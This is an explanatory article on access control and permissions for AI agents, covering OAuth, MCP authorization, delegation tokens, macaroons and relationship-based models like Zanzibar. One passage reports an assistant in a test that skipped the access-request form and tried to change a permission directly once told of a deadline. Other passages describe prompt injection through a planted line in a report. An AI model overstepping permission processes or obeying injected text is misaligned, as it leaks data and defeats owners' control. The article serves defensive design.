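# Access control and permissions for AI agents

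## Principals, resources, permissions and checks

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may do what to which data and services, and blocks everything else. File systems, databases, payment services and office software depend on it, and so do AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that opens a file, sends an email or pays an invoice. A tool call is the agent's request to run one of these tools with particular arguments, and access control determines whether the call goes through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

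Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. People often confuse the two, but a system can identify a requester correctly and still make the wrong decision about what to allow. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes an idealised system that separates them. Programs in it share nothing and communicate only by messages. The system puts the sender's number at the head of each message, and the sender cannot alter it. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The receiver can then identify the sender and apply its own rules to decide whether to answer.

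A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold permissions and be held responsible for actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the standard tutorial on the subject, calls the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system. A resource is anything whose use the system controls, such as a file, a record, a single field, an account or an operation. A permission allows a principal to perform a stated action on a stated resource, possibly under conditions. The policy is the stored set of rules and facts the system uses to decide whether to allow each request.

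In an ordinary office task, Alice might ask an agent named Planner to summarise a folder called Q3, which holds a report and a staff table with a salary column. She also asks Planner to buy one data set for at most $100, to have a second agent, Reader, review the draft, and to send the finished summary to Bo, a partner outside the company. The part of her authority that Alice gives Planner for this job is a grant. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, work through a similar task and observe that each step needs its own permission. For instance, access to a document need not include authority to send it.

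### The access matrix

Lampson's general model of such permissions is a table, the access matrix. Its rows stand for the parties that act (he called them domains; here they are principals), its columns for the resources, and each cell lists what the row's principal may do to the column's resource. Part of the matrix for Alice's task might look like this:

| | Q3 report | Staff table | Draft summary |
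|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | owner, read, write | read* | owner, read, write |
| **Planner** | read | read | read, write |
| **Reader** | – | – | read |

The matrix also determines who can change it. The owner of a resource can add permissions on it for anyone, so Alice, who owns the report, can let Reader see it. She does not own the staff table, but the asterisk on her "read" permission marks what Lampson called a copy flag. The flag lets her copy that permission to another principal and choose whether the copy also carries the flag. Alice gave Planner a copy without the flag, so Planner cannot pass the permission on to Reader. Lampson introduced the flag because without it nobody could stop an "undebugged" subordinate program from giving access away. People now have a similar worry about agents.

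Real systems rarely store the whole access table, since most of its cells are empty and a public file would need an entry for every principal. Instead, they store it by column or by row. A column kept with its resource is an access control list. The staff table's list, for example, names Alice and Planner. A row kept with its principal is a set of capabilities, each of which pairs a resource with the actions allowed on it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that the holder presents to prove it may have access. Lists make it easy to find out who can read the staff table, while capabilities make it easy to find out everything Planner can access. Many systems use both. Lampson noted that when a file is opened, the system checks the list once and then issues a capability for the reads that follow.

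A list and a set of tickets can hold the same information at a given moment, but they behave differently when permissions change. Deleting Planner's entry from a list ends its access at the next check, while a ticket Planner already holds stays valid until another mechanism cancels it.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Few organisations fill in cells one at a time. Three families of models compute them from something more compact.

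Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and assigns roles to principals. A company could define an "analyst" role with permission to read every quarterly folder and assign it to Alice. This is simple to administer, but Surapani and colleagues judge it too coarse for deciding whether to allow individual tool calls. In their example, a "support assistant" role bundles permissions that should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

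Attribute-based access control checks properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against rules, as defined by the US standards institute (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*). For example, a rule could permit a purchase when the price is at most $100. The decisions are only as reliable as the properties they use. If the system has no reliable source for a property, such as the purpose of a call, Surapani and colleagues expect it either to refuse too many requests or to rely on attributes that came from the model it is supposed to control.

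Relationship-based access control derives permissions from stored records of relationships, called relation tuples. For example, an agent called Planner may read a report because the report is in the Q3 folder, Alice owns that folder, and Planner works for Alice. This approach suits shared folders and teams, but it has no natural way to express whether a sequence of steps stays within the purpose Alice intended.

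### One tool call, from proposal to result

Suppose Planner has found a suitable data set at $80. The language model inside Planner outputs structured text that names a purchasing tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model receives the text, and an enforcement point intercepts the call before anything runs. The enforcement point does not need to contain the rules, because it queries a decision point, which holds or consults the policy and computes permit or deny.

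A standard format for that question has existed since January 2026, when OpenID, a standards body for online identity, approved the specification by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*. A request has a subject, an action and a resource, plus an optional context such as the time of day. Planner's purchase would come out roughly as follows:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "planner" },
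  "action":   { "name": "buy", "properties": { "price_usd": 80 } },
  "resource": { "type": "dataset", "id": "retail-figures" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-10-07T10:15Z" }
}
```

The decision point replies with true or false, and may add reasons or a demand for stronger authentication. If the reply is true, the enforcement point lets the purchase run, and the result returns to the model as text it can use in choosing its next step. A price of $120 should produce false, in which case the standard forbids the enforcement point from letting the request proceed. The model then receives a report that the call failed, and may look for something cheaper. A fault in evaluating an individual request within a batch also counts as false. This matches Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access needs a positive reason. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that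 grants access tends to show up quickly as a refusal, while a mistake in one that excludes access may let people in unnoticed.

For agents, most of the remaining work is translating tool calls into such questions. OpenID's *AuthZEN Working Group* has a draft that maps MCP messages, including the parameters of a call, to decision requests. Each request has only one subject, and the format leaves open whether that should be Planner or Alice, so someone has to choose.

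The location of the enforcement point also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements, from a guard right beside the model to a check inside the service that owns the resource, and find a consistent trade-off. A guard near the model has access to the task and the steps that led to the call, but software can bypass it by reaching the tool another way. A check near the resource is hard to bypass, but the service often receives only a valid credential, without Alice's instructions. A sandbox, which confines a program at the operating system level, can stop Planner from deleting files on the host machine but cannot determine whether the email to Bo is part of the job. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layering several checks.

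### Why the model does not decide

Surapani and colleagues insist that an agent's choice of tool is only a proposal, to be considered when deciding whether to authorise the action. The choice can be mistaken for approval, particularly when developers have trained or instructed the model to refuse improper requests. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from what it is authorised to do.

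Reliability is one reason for the distinction. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical checker that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That might be tolerable if the errors were random, but an attacker can search for inputs that fall into the remaining 1%. Nobody can at present prove that a language model will apply a policy to every input, and the same prompt may produce different outputs on different runs. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's compliance leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor to examine. They still treat training as a first filter, because it measurably lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions and so leaves less for the outer checks to catch.

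Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial describe what an outer check must do. The first is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also calls for caution about storing the results of earlier checks. If the system has recorded that Planner may read the report and Alice then withdraws the permission, it must update the record.

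The second principle, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It mainly serves to limit the damage from an accident or error. Planner should therefore not have permission to edit the Q3 report, since writing a summary doesn't require it, and should not be able to spend more than $100. In practice, agents often get far more access than they need. In *AC4A*, a framework for limiting what agents can reach, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe agent systems as all-or-nothing. To have an agent add one event to a calendar, a user has to give it the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read or change every other entry.

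### What agents change

Least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs. For a conventional app, a developer writes a fixed program and lists the permissions it uses, and others can inspect the code to check whether it needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such program, only a request in natural language. Their example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy would allow access only to that issue and its comment box, and it can't be written until the user makes the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the agent's working memory already holds text from the web.

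Different ways of getting the same result may also require different permissions. Zhou and Zhang's assistant can process its records locally or through a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Planner would face the same choice with the staff table. Alice's instruction to "summarise Q3" doesn't specify how to process the table, and a good summary would not show whether Planner used a permitted method.

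Prompt injection occurs when an agent's model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Someone who contributed a page to the Q3 report could include a line telling any assistant to email the staff table to an outside address. Planner's model receives the report and Alice's request as one stretch of text and may act on both. Agents legitimately take direction from what they read, so filtering out all instructions would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. They distinguish an attack from a sensible adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority, so that a document may inform the agent's decisions but not permit them.

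An outer check helps here even if the model is completely fooled. If Planner may send mail only to Bo, the enforcement point refuses the call to the outside address. The check helps less if the injected line is an instruction to put the salaries in the summary, because Planner may read the table and may write to Bo, so each call passes on its own. Saltzer and Schroeder described controls that persist after information is released as "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they found systems with such controls rare and incomplete.

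Agents may also pass work to other agents. Planner's request to Reader is a delegation, in which one principal lets another use some of its authority. Reader should receive the draft but not access to the folder that contains it. Zhou and Zhang note that a second agent can continue delegated work after the first has changed its plan.

### What to trust

Research on agent permissions usually starts from the threat model that Sharma and Grossman set out. The agent and its underlying language model are untrusted, whatever their origin or purpose. Even without malice, an agent asked to find a good flight may buy one, and an agent asked to find room in a calendar may delete meetings. The component that checks permissions and the set of permissions it enforces are trusted. Sharma and Grossman also trust applications to identify accurately which resources a call touches, for example that a request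 to delete entries on a certain date needs write permission for that date.

The checker is easier to trust because it can be a small, conventional program that people can inspect and test. The policy is harder to trust when a person or another model has to derive it from a sentence typed a moment earlier. Sharma and Grossman call access control necessary but insufficient, because it keeps actions within the permissions given but can't make the agent choose the correct action or add a restriction that whoever wrote the policy forgot. If Alice grants "read" on the whole of Q3, the permission includes the salary column, and a checker that works perfectly will let Planner read every figure.

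## On whose authority an agent acts

Whoever connects Planner to the company's services has to choose the subject of its requests. Planner can use Alice's own identity, so services treat its calls as hers. It can use a service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software and is shared by everyone who uses it. Or it can be a separate principal that acts for Alice under a recorded delegation.

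### Alice's request under each arrangement

Impersonation, in which the agent uses Alice's identity, takes the least work because existing services already recognise her. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, traces the practice to OAuth, the widely used standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application calls one service. But an agent may act hours after its user has logged off and may call several services in one task. Developers who use OAuth unmodified therefore end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, permanent key, and either way they lose the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide.

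When Planner impersonates Alice, it has every permission she has. It can edit the Q3 report because she owns it. It can give Reader access to the staff table because her permission has the copy flag, which Planner's copy of the permission lacked. The $100 limit exists only in the text of her request, so a $120 purchase succeeds if Alice could have made it herself.

A service account has to cover the needs of all its users, so it tends to have more permissions than any one of them. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. If an assistant like this runs on a shared administrator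 account, the change goes through, and the log shows the account but not the person who wanted the access.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires each agent to have its own identity and to act only under a delegation from a user. Services can then apply Planner's row of the access matrix instead of Alice's, and Alice can end Planner's access without changing her own. However, every service has to recognise both the agent and the user in a call.

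| | Planner as Alice | Planner on a service account | Planner as itself, for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit the Q3 report** | succeeds | succeeds if any user's work needs it | fails |
| **Pass the staff table to Reader** | succeeds | depends on the account | fails |
| **Buy a data set for $120** | succeeds within Alice's own limit | succeeds within the account's limit | fails |
| **Name in the log** | Alice | the service account | Planner, for Alice |

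The last column assumes that services check the delegation as well as Planner's identity.

### The confused deputy

Shared accounts have a hazard that predates AI agents by decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write any file in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

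Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to put output there. It can't refuse names in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to extend it for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence, and finding the error would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

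In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority then correctly failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities concerned things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities, the tickets that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would hand over a ticket for the output file. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model of programs that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally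 different, and formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks.

An assistant that runs on a service account is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose Alice's colleague Dan is allowed to read the Q3 report but not the staff table. He asks the assistant for the salaries, and the database lets the assistant open the table because the service account has permission. In a 2022 message to a mailing list of the W3C, the web standards body, Karp explains why many services work this way. The service authenticates the user before it accepts the request. It then opens the file with its own credential, the only one it has, so it needs permission on every file that any user might name.

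Impersonation prevents the problem in Dan's case, because a session that runs as Dan has only Dan's permissions. It doesn't help when the misleading text comes from a document. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in untrusted content. The outsider who planted a line in the Q3 report can't read the staff table, but Planner, running as Alice, can read it and send it anywhere. An agent with its own identity has the same weakness if services check only what the agent may do. If they also check the delegation, they limit the damage to what Alice delegated.

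Capabilities also protect less when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's compiler was a fixed program that would always use the statistics ticket for statistics, but an injected sentence may lead Planner to combine its tickets in ways Alice never intended.

### Combining the user's permissions with the grant

These failures lead to a rule for each call. If Planner could do things that Alice may not, she could use it to get round her own limits, as Dan did with the assistant. Every action therefore has to be among those the policy permits her. If Planner could also do things that she may do but has not handed over, her grant would limit nothing, so every action has to fall within the grant as well. Let P(Alice) stand for the set of actions the policy permits Alice at the moment of the call, and G for the set in her grant. Planner may then perform only the actions in both:

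```
allowed(Planner for Alice) = P(Alice) ∩ G
```

Editing the Q3 report is in P(Alice) but not in G, so the agent may not do it. If Alice carelessly grants "read every quarterly folder" and one of those folders belongs to the board, reading that folder is in G but not in P(Alice), so the agent may not do that either. The actions that the organisation allows agents to take form a third set, and the agent may do only what is in all three. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the agent's operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools a user has no right to use.

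Alice can grant only permissions she has, but she may lose them later, so P(Alice) needs to be checked at every call. If she moves to another department on Wednesday and loses access to the staff table, a grant from Monday still lists it. Ibrahim and Li therefore want each action checked against the authority the agent has at the time of the request, and they store delegations as edges in a graph that the check can use.

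The rule extends to chains of agents. If Planner gives Reader a narrower grant H, Reader may take only the actions in P(Alice) ∩ G ∩ H. Intersecting with another set can only remove actions, so authority may shrink as it passes from one agent to the next but never grow. This property, called attenuation, needs no separate rule.

Suppose the company runs one assistant for the whole team and lets it read everything in the Q3 folder. Alice and Dan each ask it to summarise the folder, under the same grant. The intersection contains the report and the staff table for Alice but only the report for Dan, so his summary has no salaries in it. If the assistant used a service account, both would have received both files. The result depends on the assistant attaching the right user to each call. In a group chat with both of them, it is safest to use only the permissions they share, since both will see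 the answer. The rule also doesn't help if the assistant reads the table for Alice in the morning and answers Dan from memory in the afternoon, because there is no new file access to check. Nor does it limit totals, so two agents that may each buy one data set can buy two between them.

Some legitimate work appears to break the rule. Tymshare's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its users could not write to, and a user may ask an assistant to obtain access that she does not yet have. Vuppala handles this with a separate service, the only component that can change permissions. The agent files a request on the user's authority, and a designated person approves it. The service then reads the approved details from the stored request, not from the agent, and checks that the approver still has authority over the resource. Each step stays within the permissions of the party responsible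 for it, and the agent never holds the credential that can change permissions.

### OAuth scopes, token exchange and detailed requests

A system can apply the intersection rule only if the service that receives a call can determine from the call's credentials who is calling, for whom, and under what grant.

In an ordinary OAuth exchange, Planner's software sends Alice's browser to an authorisation server with a list of scopes, short labels such as `files:read`. Alice approves, the server issues an access token, and the software attaches the token to its requests. As Ibrahim and Li point out, scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what the user may do. The service that holds the resource still has to decide that. If it checks both the scope and Alice's current permissions, Planner gets the intersection of the two. If it checks only the scope, Planner can still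 use a resource after Alice has lost access to it.

A scope can separate reading from writing, or mail from files, but it can't specify a single file, recipient or price unless the service defines a label for each. A token's scopes are also fixed once the server issues it. Basic OAuth has no efficient way to represent an agent that delegates to another agent.

Token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693, deals with identity. Planner's software presents a token for Alice and one for Planner, and receives a new token that names both. The contents might be:

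```
{
  "sub":   "alice",
  "act":   { "sub": "planner" },
  "aud":   "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail:send"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose authority the call uses, `act` names the party acting for that person, and `aud` (for "audience") names the service that should accept the token. A log can now record "Planner, for Alice". If Planner passes the work to Reader, a further exchange can put Reader in the `act` field with Planner nested inside it. The standard doesn't allow services to base decisions on nested names, so the token preserves the history of a delegation but not the limits set at each step.

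Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace the short label with a structured description:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type":      "send_document",
  "actions":   ["send"],
  "document":  "q3-summary-v3",
  "recipient": "bo@partner.example"
}]
```

This can express Alice's actual instruction, but the mail service has to define the type, give each field a meaning and check the fields on every call, which is much more work than recognising a label. As Vuppala notes, neither extension settles what a user may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

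### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current authorisation rules for MCP, dated 28 July 2026, which use OAuth. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, acts as the protected service, and an MCP client makes calls on a user's behalf. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the scopes the request needs and directions for finding its authorisation server. The client then opens a browser, the user approves, and the client repeats the request with a token.

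The client must state which server it wants the token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server must not pass on a token it has received, so Planner's mail tool needs a second token to look up Bo in a separate address book. Without these rules, a hostile tool could use the token Alice approved for it on her other services. The same document covers a confused deputy problem specific to MCP, which arises when a server relays requests to an outside service under one fixed identity for all its clients. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code could then obtain a token without the user's consent, so the relaying server must get that consent for each newly registered client.

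When a call needs more than the token allows, the server returns an error that lists the missing scopes. The client should then request a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the new ones, so that it keeps the permissions other operations need. This is convenient, but permissions accumulate over a long task. By the time Planner sends the summary, its token for a server may include every scope it has needed there since the task began.

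Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the local environment. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reviews the six authorisation changes in the July version and finds no new concept among them. They mostly tighten the links between clients, servers and the authorities that issue tokens. One requires a client to check which authority sent a response, if the response names one. A single client may deal with many authorities, and without this check a hostile one could trick the client into sending it a code issued by an honest one.

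The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists neither token exchange nor Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on. MCP's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) acknowledges that the current design assumes a person will approve access in a browser, but that callers are increasingly agents with their own identities, which act for absent users or delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. The maintainers plan to add agent identity and token exchange. For now, according to the MCP roadmap page (2026), existing servers rely on long-lived tokens and on API keys that users paste in, which recreates the problem of service accounts with broad access.

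### Delegation tokens and macaroons

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from an ordinary identity provider. The second identifies and describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, authorises that agent to act for that user. The user signs the delegation token, which includes an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn it. Before granting access, a service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token.

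This gives evidence that Alice knowingly authorised Planner, which a token naming both parties doesn't provide by itself. The delegation token can also carry scope limits and a summary of the agent's goal. The authors suggest the summary could help a service direct the agent to useful functions. But a service can't apply a prose summary as a rule, so the scope limits are still needed to restrict the agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires services to validate every delegation in a chain and doesn't allow any step to pass on more permissions than the delegator had.

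Macaroons enforce that requirement with cryptography. A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer but can't remove any. It relies on a keyed hash, H, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key k:

```
s0 = H(k,  "may send mail as Alice")
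s1 = H(s0, "recipient is bo@partner.example")
s2 = H(s1, "document is q3-summary-v3")
```

The mail service gives Alice's software the first text and the code s0. Her software adds the two restrictions, using each code as the key for the next, and gives Planner only the three texts and s2. Planner can add another restriction, such as a deadline, by computing H(s2, "before noon"), and pass the result to another agent. To remove the restriction on the document, it would need s1, which it can't recover from s2. When the mail service receives the macaroon, it recomputes the chain from k, compares the final code with the one it received, and checks each restriction against the request.

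A macaroon can carry any restriction that the receiving service knows how to test, which rules out judgements such as "only if the summary is ready". Anyone who obtains a plain macaroon can use it within its limits, so it doesn't prove that the sender is Planner. It also can't correct an overly broad grant. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by matching their meaning to the task and then issues macaroons. The selection may depend on a model and can be wrong, and the cryptography guarantees only that later holders don't widen the selected scopes.

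### How restrictions get lost between policy and credential

Alice's instruction to send a particular summary to Bo may be translated into several formats before any mail leaves the company. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a system correctly records the permitted content and recipient in its policy, but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine and accepts the message, regardless of its content or recipient. Each component follows its own rules, and checking the credential more carefully would not help because it doesn't specify the permitted content or recipient.

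Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a translation has to meet:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls make possible. The mapping α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls must make possible only effects that the policy permits.

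In Alice's case, ⟦P⟧ contains a single effect, sending the summary to Bo. With a `mail:send` token and no other check, E(M(P)) contains every message the mail service could send from her account. One of them is a request to send file 83 to an outside address. If file 83 is the staff table, α turns this into "send the staff table to an outsider", which is not in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if Planner never sends such a message, because the condition concerns what the controls allow, not what the agent does.

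The system can restore the missing limits by putting them in the credential, as a detailed request or a macaroon does, and having the mail service check them. It can also keep the broad token away from Planner and have an enforcement point in front of the mail service compare each message with the policy. Controls that block some permitted messages still meet the condition, though they prevent some useful work.

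According to Zhou and Zhang, a machine can check the condition when three requirements hold. First, the policy and the descriptions of what tools do must be written in a language simple enough that a program can always reach an answer, such as rules over a finite set of values, or Datalog, a restricted logic language. Second, the mapping α must include every resource that an argument might refer to. For example, if Planner sends mail to a list called "partners", α must count everyone on the list as a recipient. Third, the agent must have no way to bypass the checks. If a policy concerns the order of actions or running totals, the comparison must cover whole histories of actions instead of single actions.

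Tool descriptions are the hardest part to keep accurate. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list the resources each tool operation may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. If a contract leaves out an effect, a proof based on it can approve a system that leaks data. After an update, for example, a mail tool might start sending drafts to an outside spelling service while keeping the same name and arguments. Alice's policy and Planner's token would be unchanged, but the condition would not hold again until someone corrected the contract and reran the check.

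## Permission as a path through a graph of relationships

The rule for combining a user's permissions with a grant depends on P(Alice), the set of actions the policy permits her. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) computes that set from stored facts about relationships, so no administrator has to write it out in full. Alice can open most of the files she uses because she belongs to a team, the team has access to a folder, and the files are in the folder. If she leaves the team, an administrator deletes one fact, her membership, and she loses every permission that depended on it.

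### Tuples, usersets and checks

Ibrahim and Li define a relation tuple as a triple (o, ℓ, x), where o is an object, ℓ is a relation such as "owner" or "parent", and x is a principal or another object. Objects include groups and teams as well as files. Each tuple is an arrow labelled ℓ from o to x. Together, the arrows form the authorisation graph, whose nodes are the principals and objects.

A userset is the set of principals that hold a given relation to a given object, written Users(o, ℓ). Users(report, viewer), for example, contains everyone who may view the report. A check tests whether a particular principal u is in the set:

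```
Check(u, ℓ, o)  is true exactly when  u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)
```

The enforcement point translates an action into a relation, so a request to read the report becomes a check on "viewer". An agent can also be a principal in the graph.

In a lightly simplified form of the notation that Google uses, three facts about Alice's company look like this:

```
group:sales#member@user:alice
folder:q3#viewer@group:sales#member
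doc:report#parent@folder:q3
```

The part before `#` is the object, the next part is the relation, and the part after `@` is whoever or whatever has that relation to the object. In the second line, the last part is a userset, the members of the sales group, so that tuple lets everyone in sales view the folder, including people who join later.

### From social networks to Zanzibar

Social networks popularised settings such as "friends of friends", which depend on how two people are connected. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, turned the idea into a general model. He argued that a role is a property of one person, and that one can do little more with such properties than combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Relations between two people can also be chained, so that "friend" followed by "friend" gives "friend of a friend". Designers of role-based systems had resorted to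 roles with parameters, such as manager(john), to express a relation between two people as a property of one.

Fong's system keeps a graph of people, gives every resource an owner, and attaches to each resource a formula that the owner and the requester must satisfy. The formulas are written in modal logic, which describes a graph from the viewpoint of one node. The formula ⟨parent⟩φ is true of a person if φ is true of at least one of their parents, and the symbol a is true only of the requester. When evaluated at the owner, ⟨parent⟩⟨parent⟩a therefore gives the owner's grandparents access. To evaluate it, a program follows "parent" arrows outward from the owner, and the formula limits how deep the search goes.

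Bruns, Fong and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, moved to hybrid logic, which adds names for nodes. The variables own and req stand for the owner and the requester, and the operator @own moves the evaluation to the owner:

```
@own ⟨friend⟩ (req ∨ ⟨friend⟩ req)         friends, and friends of friends
@own (⟨teammate⟩ req ∧ ⟨friend⟩ req)       friends who are also teammates
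```

The second formula works because req is true of exactly one person. If req could be true of several people, an owner whose teammate and friend were different people would satisfy the formula.

Bruns and colleagues also define a policy as purely relational when its outcome depends only on how the owner and the requester are connected. "A married friend of the owner" is purely relational, but "anyone who is married" is not, because a stranger could gain access by marrying, without becoming connected to the owner. They also give a procedure for checking formulas, and any formula it accepts is guaranteed to define a relational policy.

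These models kept only people in the graph. In *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS*, Rizvi, Fong and colleagues (2015) followed a proposal by Crampton and Sellwood to include resources and groups, and built the result into a medical records system used in many countries. The system's existing roles could restrict patient records to doctors, but not to each patient's own doctor. The new access check had to read a patient's relationships, but these were medical data, and reading them through the system's guarded functions triggered the check again. The developers avoided this loop by giving the checker a separate, unguarded route to the data. Because the relationships are both medical data and the basis for access decisions, anyone who can edit them may also be able to change who gets access to the record.

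In *Zanzibar* (2019), Pang, Cáceres and colleagues describe a single Google service that stores permissions and answers checks for hundreds of applications, including Drive, Calendar, Photos and YouTube. Zanzibar uses tuples and a handful of operations on usersets, which are less expressive than logical formulas with variables but easier to evaluate quickly. OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source systems based on this design. AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB, credits the Zanzibar paper with making ReBAC popular outside applications that already organised their data as graphs.

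### Rules that build usersets

Zanzibar's clients write one rule, called a userset rewrite, for all objects of a type. For example, a rule can state that every editor of a document may also view it, which would otherwise require a separate tuple for each document. Userset rewrites combine the following operations. The middle column shows their form in OpenFGA.

| Operation | Example | Userset it produces |
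|---|---|---|
| **Direct tuples** | `[user]` | principals that tuples name, individually or through another userset |
| **Computed userset** | `editor` | everyone who has a different relation to the same object |
| **Tuple to userset** | `viewer from parent` | everyone who has the relation to an object that this one points to |
| **Union** | `A or B` | everyone in either set |
| **Intersection** | `A and B` | everyone in both sets |
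| **Exclusion** | `A but not B` | everyone in the first set who is absent from the second |

A set of rules for the company's documents, slightly abbreviated, could be:

```
type group
    define member: [user, group#member]
type folder
    define viewer: [user, group#member]
type doc
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner:  [user]
    define editor: [user] or owner
    define viewer: [user] or editor or viewer from parent
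```

The square brackets limit what a tuple may name directly, which OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* calls a type restriction. Under these rules, a tuple can make a folder, but not a person, the parent of a document. The last line lets a document inherit viewers from its folder. If someone moves the report to another folder, changing one tuple updates the inherited viewers.

A mistake in a rule can also have wide effects, as an error in the last line would affect every document at once. Rules can also be long: Pang and colleagues report that the median Zanzibar configuration file has nearly 500 lines, and some have thousands.

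### One check by hand

In the original task Alice owns the report. Suppose for now that she doesn't, and that the three tuples above are the only ones in the system. Planner's enforcement point needs the result of Check(alice, viewer, doc:report). The rule for "viewer" has three branches, and the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for tuples that name viewers of the report directly, and finds none.
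2. It looks for editors of the report. There are no editor tuples and no owner tuples, so this branch is false as well.
3. It looks up the report's parent and finds the Q3 folder. The check now becomes Check(alice, viewer, folder:q3).
4. The only viewer tuple for the folder names the members of sales, so the next check is Check(alice, member, group:sales).
5. A tuple names Alice as a member of sales. This check is true, so the two checks that depended on it are true, and Alice may view the report.

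Steps 4 and 5 follow the general formula that Pang and colleagues give for relations without rewrite rules, where U is a user and o#r a userset:

```
CHECK(U, o#r) =  there is a tuple o#r@U
              or there is a tuple o#r@o'#r' for which CHECK(U, o'#r') is true
```

The permission corresponds to a path from the report to the Q3 folder, then to the sales group, then to Alice. Deleting any one of the three tuples breaks the path. Zanzibar evaluates the branches of a rule in parallel and cancels the remaining work as soon as one branch determines the answer.

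### Exclusions and loops

Now suppose the company wants to be able to shut individual people out of a document. It adds a relation and changes the last rule:

```
define blocked: [user]
define viewer:  ([user] or editor or viewer from parent) but not blocked
```

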